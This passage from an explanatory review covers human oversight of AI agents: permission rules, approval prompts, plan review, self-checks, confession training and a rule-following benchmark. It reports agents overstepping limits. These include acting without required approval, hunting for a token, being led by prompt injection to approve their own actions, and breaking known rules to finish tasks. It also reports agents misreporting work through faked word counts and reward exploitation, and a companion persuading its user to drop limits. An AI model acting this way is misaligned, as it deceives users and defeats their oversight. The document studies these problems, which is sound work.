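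The assignment to groups was not entirely random, because 19 of the 35 people in the rules group came from a later round of recruitment for that group alone. This doesn't seem to explain the result, since among the participants originally assigned at random, the rules did even worse, blocking 25.0 points less than approval of every action did.

The rules also did not clearly save time. They saved an adjusted 12.9 seconds compared with approving every action, but the interval runs from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. Setting the rules took about 31 of the 128.8 seconds, judging by the time participants spent on prompts. People would not have to repeat that step every day, so the saving could grow with longer use.

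Unlike the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex, the automated reviewer in this experiment never blocked anything. It allowed eight necessary actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants approved 46% of the overreach. If the reviewer had blocked those ten actions, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also the airport ride and two harmless deletions. The 14.5 points therefore compare the rules with people who answered a shorter list of prompts, and provide little evidence about a reviewer that makes the final decision.

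### Most rules postponed the decision

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. Most decisions therefore came back to them as prompts:

| Rule | Overreach actions it covered | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |

A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. The software followed the rules, but most of them specified very little.

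This explains why the rules gave so little protection. They gave less than having no rules at all entirely because of how the rules group answered the prompts. An "ask" rule produces the same prompt that the first group saw for every action, but the rules group approved 67% of the overreach it was asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. If the rules group had approved each action as often as the first group did, it would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, almost the same as the first group's 59.6%.

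Yan could not determine why they approved more. Cautious people may have chosen "never" and so not been prompted, leaving more permissive people to answer. That may explain part of the difference on private data, where 10 of 35 people chose "never", but it can't explain the difference on the lounge pass. Nineteen of the 31 people asked about the pass said yes, so even if the other four had all refused, 54% of the group would have approved, compared with 32% in the first group. People who have just set rules may also feel that they have already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this.

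"Ask" was often a reasonable choice, because a single rule for all spending, for example, cannot distinguish the airport ride from the lounge pass. Before the simulated day, participants judged two examples from each category, such as a small fee needed for a task and an optional purchase nobody had requested. When they wanted the two examples treated differently, they set the category to "ask" in 53 of 66 cases. The choice was clearer for private data, where "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful. Still, 23 people chose "ask" for that category, though they could not know what would happen during the day.

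Some software practitioners are also reluctant to decide in advance. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22% refused blanket permissions and preferred to be asked each time.

Counting every approval of overreach as a failure is too strict, however. A person who accepts an offer of $12 travel insurance has authorised the purchase, even if it was not part of the original task. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked about calling the airport to confirm the flight said yes, and few people would call that a safety problem. The cases where people went against their own earlier answers are more worrying. Participants received 56 prompts about kinds of action to which they had earlier said "never", and they approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or stopped being careful.

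People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so user complaints would probably not reveal the weaker protection. Yan suggests that an interface should show which actions would trigger prompts before someone chooses "ask". It could also propose a narrower rule after repeated approvals, such as sending messages to one person automatically. The user would have to confirm the new rule, but someone who had approved the earlier requests out of fatigue might approve that too.

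### Why individual approval worked better here than in coding

People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach in this experiment, while Anthropic's 1,053 testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The two studies differ in several ways, and nobody has varied these conditions within one experiment, so any explanation for the difference in results is an interpretation.

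| | Simulated day | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 50 or more in long sessions |
| Bad actions | 7 of 18 | 1 per session |
| Wording | Plain descriptions, such as "Read your private messages" | Shell commands |
| Participants | People outside the software industry | Paid professional testers |
| Their task | Supervising the assistant | Coding, with prompts as interruptions |

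The number of prompts can explain only a small part of the gap, because Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

The share of bad actions probably matters more. Someone who sees a questionable request at every second or third prompt, as the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues did, has a reason to keep reading. But a higher share does not always help. In the automated-review group, seven of ten prompts concerned overreach, and people refused slightly less of the overreach than those who saw it in seven of eighteen prompts.

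The wording should also help, since "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" makes the action and its price clear to the reader, which a shell command rarely does.

A lack of technical knowledge can't explain why Anthropic's testers missed more than Yan's participants, because the testers' expertise should have given them an advantage. Attention is a better explanation. Yan's participants only had to decide, and their instructions compared the job to supervising a new assistant, whereas Anthropic's testers also had to produce code.

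In everyday use, a personal assistant would probably overreach much less often than seven times in 18 actions, and its user would be busy with other things. Both differences make everyday use more like the coding sessions, so 59.6% is probably too optimistic, even with clear wording.

### Writing, translating and enforcing a rule

Yan's system is one of many designs. Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, and tried out five commercial agents. They describe each design by how the user states a rule, how the system turns the rule into a form it can apply, and what enforces it.

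| Stage | Options, from least to most user control |
|---|---|
| Writing | Nothing to write; ordinary language; security labels; fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never"; structured rules; program code |
| Translating | A model guesses the rules from the request; a model converts the user's text; a fixed procedure converts it; the system uses the rule exactly as written |
| Enforcing | The agent's own compliance; checks by the makers of tools; a model that judges each action; code written by a model; ordinary code; the person |

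AgentSpec lets users write rules as program code. In Progent, they write structured rules and choose how the system responds to a violation. IsolateGPT asks the user, remembers the answer and applies it to later requests. Security labels mark data as public or private, so the system can stop private data from reaching a tool that anyone can read.

Michael and Roesner found three aims that recur across the proposals:

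- Twelve try to spare users effort, by accepting ordinary language or predicting what the user would want.
- Eleven state their rules in a formal notation with an exact meaning.
- Twelve enforce the rules deterministically, which means that the same rule and the same action always produce the same decision. This count includes systems that leave the decision to the person.

No proposal fully combines low effort, deterministic enforcement and formal rules. Five combine low effort with deterministic enforcement, and two combine low effort with formal rules. Michael and Roesner think a system with all three is achievable, and name two that come close. AC4A accepts ordinary language or fixed choices but lacks a formal definition of its rules, while PRUDENTIA has formal rules but prompts the user too often.

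The aims conflict because ordinary language is easy to write but can be read in several ways. If a model interprets a rule, its mistakes become part of that rule, however strictly the software enforces it. Yan's proxy has a similar problem, even though its choices are simple and ordinary code applies them. A "never" rule misses 14% of tools because a model decides which tools the rule covers.

Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. This is a serious omission because users can't foresee every case when they write rules and will need to correct the rules later.

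### Settings that do less than they promise

Commercial agents generally let people change their settings, but Michael and Roesner found several gaps when they tested them in mid-2026:

- In the Claude chatbot, they set the creation of email drafts to "Needs approval". Claude sometimes created a draft without asking, and the logged request stated that no approval was required. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.
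- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept its access to a folder in old sessions, and they found no way within the app to withdraw it.
- In Codex, they could turn automated review on or off for a session but not for individual tools.
- ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permissions to set. It read Gmail freely, although the ordinary chat mode asked first.

An unwanted draft does little harm because the user can delete it. But a person who chooses "Needs approval" expects a prompt, and the only stricter setting blocked the tool completely. The products may have changed since then.

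A setting can also be nothing more than a sentence in the model's instructions. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, examined this in AI companions, which are chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Some can now send messages unprompted, edit files and shop. The researchers read the code of twelve open-source projects, including ordinary assistants for comparison, and found that a user's "no" could mean very different things:

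- In Sentient, an assistant, program code holds back notifications during quiet hours.
- In N.E.K.O, a companion, code makes the agent wait longer before it suggests another game to a user who has declined one.
- In Leon, an assistant, a model first decides whether the user's reply was a refusal. If so, code makes similar suggestions less frequent. A reply like "maybe later" could go either way.
- In GAIA, another assistant, the instructions ask the model not to repeat offers that the user has declined, but no code enforces this.

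All four could give the same polite answer to a refusal, so users can't tell from the conversation which kind of limit they have.

Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. One relied on an informal agreement that her agent would consult her. The agent had once revealed her occupation in a forum post, and she had asked it to delete and revise what it had written. Another had her agent ask for confirmation before it ordered takeaway food. A third made her files read-only after the agent had changed some of them and broken its own messaging connection. A fourth deleted much of her standing instructions because the agent had told her they were too controlling. An agent can therefore persuade its user to remove a limit that exists only as written instructions.

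The researchers read the code but did not run it, and they did not check the women's accounts of their own systems. The sample is also too small to show how common advisory limits are. The researchers recommend that software for building companions include enforceable controls, such as read-only access, confirmation of individual actions and refusals stored as settings. Six of the ten women had no programming experience when they started, so they could hardly be expected to write such controls themselves.

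## Magentic-UI: agreeing on a plan before the agent acts

Before starting a particular task, the agent lists the steps it intends to take, and the person can change them. This review comes after permission rules, which people write before they know what an agent will try to do, and before permission prompts, which interrupt work already under way.

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft Research, is built around this idea. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Magentic-UI* that imperfect agents can still do useful work if a person contributes at the right moments and can do so with little effort.

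### A team with a person in it

Magentic-UI divides its work among several agents. The Orchestrator writes the plan, assigns the steps, tracks progress and gives the final answer. WebSurfer controls a web browser, Coder writes and runs programs, and FileSurfer finds, converts and reads files. Users can add agents that connect to outside tools. Everything runs in sandboxes, and WebSurfer has its own browser without the user's saved logins.

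The coordinator's list of team members also includes the user. Like every other member, the user has a written description of what they can do: use the same browser as WebSurfer, clarify the task, and solve CAPTCHAs. Each step of a plan names the member who should carry it out, so the coordinator can assign one step to the user and the next to an agent.

The shared browser makes this practical. When a person takes control, changes something on a page and hands the browser back, WebSurfer continues from the page as the person left it.

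The description of the user also tells the coordinator to try the other agents before asking for help. Mozannar and colleagues chose this wording by trying out the system, because they had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile.

### One booking, from request to result

The paper sketches the case of an employee who wants a seat on the next day's shuttle to work. With the system's other features added, the employee can change the outcome at eight points:

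1. **Request.** If the request is unclear, the coordinator asks a question before it plans anything.
2. **Plan.** The employee corrects the booking link and the pick-up spot. They can also add, delete or reorder steps, or describe a change in words. No step runs until they accept the plan.
3. **New website.** If WebSurfer needs a site outside the employee's list of allowed websites, it gives the address and the reason and asks for approval.
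4. **Takeover.** The employee pauses the agent, picks a different seat in the browser and hands control back.
5. **Obstacle.** If the shuttle is full, the agent can ask what to do. If the coordinator decides that the plan no longer works, it writes a new one for the employee to accept.
6. **Purchase.** The employee enters the payment details and approves or refuses the booking.
7. **Answer.** The employee can go through the actions and screenshots or ask follow-up questions. A question that requires new actions starts a new round of planning.
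8. **Saved plan.** A model condenses the record of the task into a plan, which the employee can edit and run again another day.

By the seventh point the shuttle is already booked, so checking the answer can reveal a mistake but not prevent it. A saved plan keeps the employee's corrections, such as the right link, but it can also keep a mistake nobody noticed.

The employee can run other tasks at the same time. A red dot marks any that are waiting for them.

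### How the system decides to ask

The developers sorted the agents' actions into three groups. Uploading a file always requires approval, scrolling a page never does, and clicking a button may. The harness therefore passes each click to a second model, which reads the proposed action and the history and answers only yes or no. Its instructions are to judge whether the action could affect safety, privacy or other people, or be hard to undo, and to involve the user when unsure.

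This avoids a weakness of Yan's consequence rules, which gave each tool one set of labels for everything it does. Magentic-UI can allow a click that opens a menu but stop one that buys a ticket. However, an attacker may be able to influence the judging model through the history it reads. Anthropic withholds most tool results from its reviewer for that reason.

Users can edit the list of allowed websites, require approval for every action, choose the underlying model and let the coordinator look up saved plans automatically. For experiments, researchers can separately switch off plan approval, requests for help and action approval.

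A person who accepts a plan agrees only to a general direction, and control over individual actions still depends on the approval system. On three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues ran, the median plan had only two steps, and an agent can take many actions within one step. The agent can also change its approach within a step without going back to the coordinator, and it often does more than the step describes.

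### What the tests measured

Mozannar and colleagues first ran Magentic-UI without a person and with every action approved automatically.

| Benchmark | Magentic-UI | Best other system listed | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA: questions that need browsing, files or code | 42.5% | 80.0% | 92.0% |
| AssistantBench: long web searches | 27.6% | 28.3% | Not given |
| WebVoyager: tasks on 15 live websites | 82.2% | 89.1% | Not given |
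| WebGames: 53 browser puzzles | 45.5% | 43.1% | 95.7% |

These results date from spring 2025 and reveal little about current agents, but they show how much a person could help the agents of that time.

To measure that help, the researchers tested Magentic-UI on 162 GAIA questions with another language model in place of the person. This simulated user commented on plans, answered when Magentic-UI got stuck, and supplied the final answer if Magentic-UI produced none.

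| Simulated user | Correct answers | Tasks in which Magentic-UI asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | None |
| A stronger model than the agents' own | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| The same model, with a human-written solution to each task | 51.9% | 10% |

The rise from 30.3% to 51.9% is 35 more correct answers. But the better-informed simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29, and the solutions it had been given often contained the correct answer. It was instructed to guide Magentic-UI without revealing that answer, but still revealed it in 6% of the tasks that Magentic-UI answered. The paper does not report how many of the 29 answers were right. If most were, much of the gain came from the simulated user's access to the solutions rather than from better planning. The 10% figure also excludes the work of commenting on plans.

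Mozannar and colleagues call these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback because a real person can step in at any time. The results would be a lower bound for a person who reads every plan, replies at once and knows how to solve the task. But a simulated user can't be distracted or bored, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice a bad plan or put up with the questions. GAIA tasks require answers, so the experiment also does not test whether people approve the right purchases or deletions.

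The researchers then watched 12 people, all with some experience of agents, use the system for an hour each. Participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing a website's tuna appetisers, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The system scored 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only 41.7% of participants said they would like to use it frequently.

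Seven of the 12 participants edited plans to add their own preferences. Six thought adding an item to a shopping cart should not require approval, while participants generally supported requiring it for payments. Four wanted the option to suggest a different action instead of only approving or refusing the one proposed. The study had no comparison group without joint planning, so it can't show whether planning together improved the results.

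The team tested safety with 24 scenarios, including direct requests for private files, fake browser updates and prompt injections. None succeeded against the default configuration. In 17 of the 22 scenarios that the appendix describes, the agent stopped and asked the user. A careless approval would still have done little damage, because the sandbox contained no secrets and the browser was not logged in to anything. That protection weakens when a user logs in to a site through the agent, which the paper advises against but many bookings require.

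When the researchers disabled the safeguards, prompt injections got the agent to leak private keys and search email for login codes. One injection got it to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions.

### When to pause for a check

Magentic-UI checks with the user when an action looks risky or the agent is stuck. An ordinary mistake early in a long task may meet neither condition, in which case the user discovers it only at the end. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a scheduling problem of deciding after which steps an agent should pause so that the whole task takes the least time.

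In an initial study, researchers watched eight people use three existing agents. When a result was wrong, people usually searched from the beginning for the first wrong step, explained the correction and waited while the agent redid everything from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula. If each kind of work takes the same time at every step, the expected time to finish from step i, with the next check after step j, is:

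T(i, j) = c + P·V(j) + Σ q(m)·[(m − i)·d + f + (j − m + 1)·r + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, and the symbols mean:

- c: the time a person needs for one check
- P: the probability that all the steps since the last check are right
- q(m): the probability that the first error is at step m
- d: the time to inspect one step
- f: the time to explain the correction
- r: the time the agent needs to redo one step
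- V(k): the shortest expected time to finish the task from step k

A program works backwards from the last step and picks the next check that makes T smallest.

Suppose a task has eight steps, the agent needs 20 seconds to redo each, and the second step is wrong. With a single check at the end, the agent redoes seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. With a check after step four, it redoes three, which takes 60 seconds. If only the eighth step is wrong, the agent redoes one step either way, and the earlier check saves only some inspection.

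In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The agent's assumed success rate was 87.5% to 93% per step, so it would complete about a third of the tasks without an error. Each person supervised every kind of task both with the scheduled checks and with a single check at the end.

Scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. They reduced it by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. People spent more time on checks in total, but each check was 38% shorter because it covered fewer steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checks.

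This is good evidence that when an agent often makes mistakes, checking along the way beats checking only at the end. It is weaker evidence for the formula, because participants never tried a simpler schedule, such as one check halfway through. Zhou and colleagues compared other schedules only in simulations.

The formula also counts only time, so a wrong payment is measured by how long it takes to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other factors and requiring checks before high-stakes actions. They see their scheduler as an addition to systems like Magentic-UI, which can already pause.

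A more basic problem is that the formula assumes people recognise an error whenever they check. Six of the seven trials in the experiment contained an error, which gave participants good reason to look carefully. Even in the preliminary study, people missed an error in 5 of 40 trials.

### Whether people notice the errors

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, but they may reject a plan only because of a preference rather than a mistake they noticed. Researchers have to plant mistakes in plans to find out whether people spot them.

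Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) did this with 214 people and five writing tasks in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Three of the plans contained an error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. People judged these plans less accurately than the sound ones.

The study also tested whether asking people a question about the plan would make them think harder. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, another had to imagine a key step failing, a third did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". The question about assumptions led to significantly better judgements than the question about failure, but not significantly better than no question.

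A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, exactly reverses the ranking of the four groups and makes the faulty plans look easier to judge than the sound ones. Yet the paper calls the two rankings consistent, so the second analysis may have swapped right and wrong answers. If it did, the adjusted result would favour asking about assumptions even over asking no question. As published, the study does not settle whether either question helps people find faulty plans.

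Participants also saw the finished draft along with the plan, so they were not deciding whether to let an agent begin. The researchers separately interviewed 12 people. Only four read the plan first, while five went straight to the draft and three used the plan mainly for reference.

Many errors occur outside the plan. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) scored the results of 12 people who did the pizza, tuna and aquarium tasks with Magentic-UI. One of nine pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten tuna lists and ten of twelve aquarium answers. The tasks and several quotations match those in the original user study, so these appear to be the same sessions.

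In six of the aquarium cases, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Nobody could have caught this error by reviewing the plan, because a step like "find the ticket prices" is sensible and the error arose only when the agent carried it out.

A sensible plan may even make such errors harder to notice. In a second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when a flowchart showed the process and 65% when a list showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display was used with different tasks, so the displays may not explain the whole difference.

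The researchers then built the list into a new interface and tested it with 12 other people. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly, compared with 73% using the old display, a difference too small to mean much. They found errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6 with the old display. One possible reason is that the interface put a green tick beside every requirement the agent classified as met, even when that was wrong. With so few participants, all these estimates are rough.

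*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports the same overconfidence in programming. Its 36 participants worked with an agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects. When participants missed a defect, they were often still highly confident, because they had run generic checks that could not expose it or had misread the evidence.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a study by He and colleagues, in which involving people in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. Joint planning is a good way for people to say what they want, but there is little evidence that it helps them catch an agent's mistakes. A person who has approved a plan still needs to check the facts the result depends on.

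### What replaced Magentic-UI

In 2026 Microsoft released a successor, MagenticLite, which uses small models that can run on a user's own computer. According to Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*, users can still watch what the agent does, take control and approve critical actions. The announcement does not list joint plan editing among the features kept. The new harness plans step by step so that the agent can change course more easily, which leaves less for a person to review at the start.

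The system also recognises critical actions differently now. Fara1.5, the model that operates the browser, is itself trained to stop at logins, payments and other critical points. Microsoft Research adjusted this training so that the model would interrupt routine form-filling less often, but the announcement gives no figure for how many critical actions it misses. The older Magentic-UI remains available on a separate branch of the project's public code, according to Microsoft's introductory page, *MagenticLite*.

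## Agents that check their own work and decide when to stop

Fara1.5 pauses before a payment because the model itself has identified that this step needs a person. This self-monitoring takes none of a person's time until the agent pauses, which makes it attractive to anyone tired of permission prompts. But it only helps if the model can judge its own work and stops when it should.

### Learning from a failed attempt

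*Reflexion* (2023) describes an early and much-copied design, which works in four steps:

1. The agent attempts a task.
2. An evaluator returns a signal, which may be no more than "passed" or "failed".
3. After a failure, the model writes a short critique of what went wrong.
4. The harness stores the critique and adds it to the prompt for the next attempt.

Suppose the firm with the overdue invoices asks an agent for a small program that sets each due date one month after the invoice date. The first version turns 31 January into 31 February, and a test fails. The model writes a note that it raised the month by one without checking whether the new month has that many days, and that it should use the last day of the month if not. With this note in its prompt, the model passes the test on its second attempt, without any retraining.

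In 2023 this loop raised success by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds in AlfWorld, a simulated household that the agent controls through text. It also improved results by 20% on HotPotQA, which asks questions that require several facts, and by up to 11% on HumanEval, which tests short programming tasks. Those figures are dated because the models were far weaker than today's, but developers still use the method. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a version that scores the record after every action and writes a critique whenever the score is zero. Its memory holds at most three critiques, so a fourth replaces the oldest, and the agent can then repeat the mistake that the lost critique described.

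### A test result and a second opinion

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to improve their answers without an evaluator, using only their own judgement. The models struggled to correct their reasoning, and sometimes did worse after trying.

The two results are compatible because a failed test gives the model new information, namely that code it had treated as correct is wrong. When the model only rereads its answer, it gets no new information, and whatever caused the original error is still there.

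Simple arithmetic shows how a second look can do harm. Let p be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. The review changes the share of right answers by:

(1 − p)·f − p·b

If an agent gets 80 of 100 answers right, and an unaided review fixes a quarter of the 20 wrong answers but breaks a tenth of the 80 right ones, the agent gains 5 right answers and loses 8, leaving 77. With a reliable test, the agent would revise only the answers that fail, so the same repairs would bring the total to 85. A more accurate agent has more right answers to break, so its unaided review must be more careful to improve the total.

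Later models are better at correcting their own reasoning than Huang and colleagues' title suggests. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the reasoning that models write out before answering maths questions. A range of models with downloadable weights often recovered, some by pointing out the error and some by continuing with the right value without mentioning it. Even models that weren't specially trained for long reasoning could do this.

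Catching a planted error is a real ability, but planted errors are probably easy to catch because they contradict what the model would otherwise have written. A model's own mistake may come from something it consistently gets wrong, which would make it harder to notice.

### How well agents predict their own success

If an agent could tell when it was likely to fail, it could pass those tasks to a person and finish the rest alone. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can predict their success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems that require changes to about four files on average. Three models attempted the tasks, and separate agents running the same models estimated the probability of success at different stages. These agents could read the code but not see any test results.

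| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before the attempt | Average estimate after reading the finished code | Average estimate after searching it for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every estimate is far too high, but a firm that knew this could correct for it by subtracting about 35 points. It matters more whether the agent gives its successes higher estimates than its failures, because otherwise no threshold will separate them.

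Kaddour and colleagues also measured how often agents gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. Agents that had read the finished code did so 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, and agents that had seen only the task and the existing code did so 53% to 64% of the time. With 100 tasks, the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that seeing the finished code helped.

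One task suggests why. Before the attempt, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution needed the exact name of a browser setting, which it couldn't look up. An agent running the same model estimated 82% after reading code that looked plausible but was wrong.

Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. But confidence also fell in successful attempts, and Claude's fell slightly further in those than in failed ones. An agent that gave up whenever its confidence dropped would have abandoned successful attempts about as readily as failing ones.

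Telling the agent to look for bugs before it gave an estimate helped. On a task that added a field to a library catalogue, an ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the code further, correctly found that the output would still leave the field out, and gave it 25%. For Claude and Gemini, the search lowered estimates more for failures than for successes, though this could again be chance. For GPT, it lowered both by about the same amount, so subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have had about the same effect. The search also raised the cost per task from 23 cents to 52.

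If a firm had accepted any work that the agent rated at 70% or more and sent the rest to a person, it would have accepted 72% of the failed attempts with ordinary review and 45% with the search for bugs.

Polling models from different companies does not help much either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the attempt on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

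Kaddour and colleagues tested only programming, and all three models have since had successors. Newer agents solve more tasks, so their overconfidence may shrink even if they are no better at telling their successes from their failures. If an agent always estimates a 75% chance of success, raising its actual success rate from 35% to 75% makes it perfectly calibrated, but its estimates still don't show which tasks it failed. A buyer should therefore ask how well an agent's confidence separates good work from bad, as well as whether its average confidence matches its success rate.

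### How often Claude Code stops to ask

In ordinary use, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers about 500,000 interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Both happened more on harder tasks, but the agent's questions increased faster. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

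The most common reasons for its stops were:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to ask for missing credentials or access (12%)
- to get approval before acting (11%)

Ideally, the agent at PocketOS would have stopped for the fourth reason, but it went looking for a token instead. Most of the other stops concern the quality of the work rather than its danger. The same is true of users' interruptions. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of them, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

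More experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the work an agent does between a user's message and its next stop. Yet experienced users also relied more on full automatic approval, which rose from roughly 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The figures fit that interpretation, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more interruptions however closely users watch.

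Watching an agent work also has limits, because few people are likely to watch a screen for as long as the longest turns last. Half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

In a separate sample of tool calls from customers' own agents, people appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes mislabeled calls as involving a person. If the difference is real, an agent's own decisions to stop matter most on the most complex tasks, where people are less involved.

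The study counts the times Claude Code stopped, but not the times it should have stopped but carried on. Anthropic concedes that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The study is therefore good evidence that the agent responds to difficulty, but weak evidence that its stops prevent harm. This is consistent with Kaddour and colleagues' findings, since a vague or ambitious request looks difficult from the start, while a failed attempt can look just like a successful one.

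### Admitting a violation afterwards

An agent may also detect that it has broken an instruction but leave this out of its report. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to disclose such violations.

After the model answers, the developer's software prompts it for a second output, called the confession. In it, the model lists every instruction the answer should have satisfied, judges whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. During training, a separate model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI compare this to an "anonymous tip line". A model that cheated keeps the reward for its answer and earns another for reporting that it cheated.

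In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model could not count reliably, so it wrote sentences of roughly the right length and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each, as if it had counted. The letter's first sentence, marked "(12)", has 11 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. Averaged across these tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it hid or overlooked depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half of the cases, and 22% if it did so in a fifth.

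Another experiment tested whether a model would learn to fool whoever grades its confessions. The researchers deliberately used a weak grader for both the main answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit it in the main answers, which got worse while their scores rose. But its confessions became more accurate over the same period, until it admitted nearly all of its violations. Apparently it was easier to earn the reward by telling the truth than by inventing a convincing story. OpenAI calls the work a small-scale proof of concept, so this result may not hold under heavier training.

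Nearly all of the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not detect its own mistake. It is reassuring that few came from deception, but this also means that confessions are least effective at catching honest mistakes. For example, a model that deleted a real database, believing it was a test database, would not report an error.

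A confession also comes after the answer, so for an agent that makes payments, it could help someone notice a wrong transfer sooner but would not prevent it. Still, this kind of training makes a confession more valuable than the PocketOS agent's account of its own violations, which it wrote in reply to an angry customer.

### Whether agents stop at a rule

An agent may understand a rule and still have to choose between obeying it and finishing the job. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 workplace scenarios built around this choice. It simulates seven organisations, including a retailer, a payments company, a health system and a university, each with internal documents, chat messages and more than 150 staff.

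In every scenario, a well-meaning user assigns an ordinary task and leaves. The agent cannot complete all of it without breaking a rule that the user has no authority to lift. A payment may lack a signature, for instance, or a mailbox may be under a legal hold. Everyone who could grant permission is away, so the only acceptable outcome is for the agent to do part of the work, stop and report. A program checks the tools' logs to see whether the agent touched the protected item.

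Lee and colleagues put the rule either in the user's instruction or only in an internal document that the task pointed to. In half of these runs, they also used the harness to push the agent to finish, as developers often do with agents that work alone for long periods. They instructed the agent at the start not to stop until the task was done, and if it stopped early, the harness sent it back to work with a reminder, up to six times. They labelled each reminder as automatic and not from the user.

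The table gives the average share of runs in which 12 models with downloadable weights broke the rule.

| Where the rule appeared | No pressure to finish | Pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Results varied widely between models. With the rule in a document and no pressure, six models broke it in 50% to 66% of runs and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. Under pressure, the rate ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Models that followed rules under one condition did not always follow them under another. Without pressure, Gemma 4 31B broke 1.5% of the rules when users stated them and 66.0% when the same rules were in documents.

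The agents had seldom overlooked the rule. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. A language model reviewed the records of 98 such violations and found that in 87 the agent had written down the rule in its reasoning before acting. The agents usually justified going ahead by citing the user's goal.

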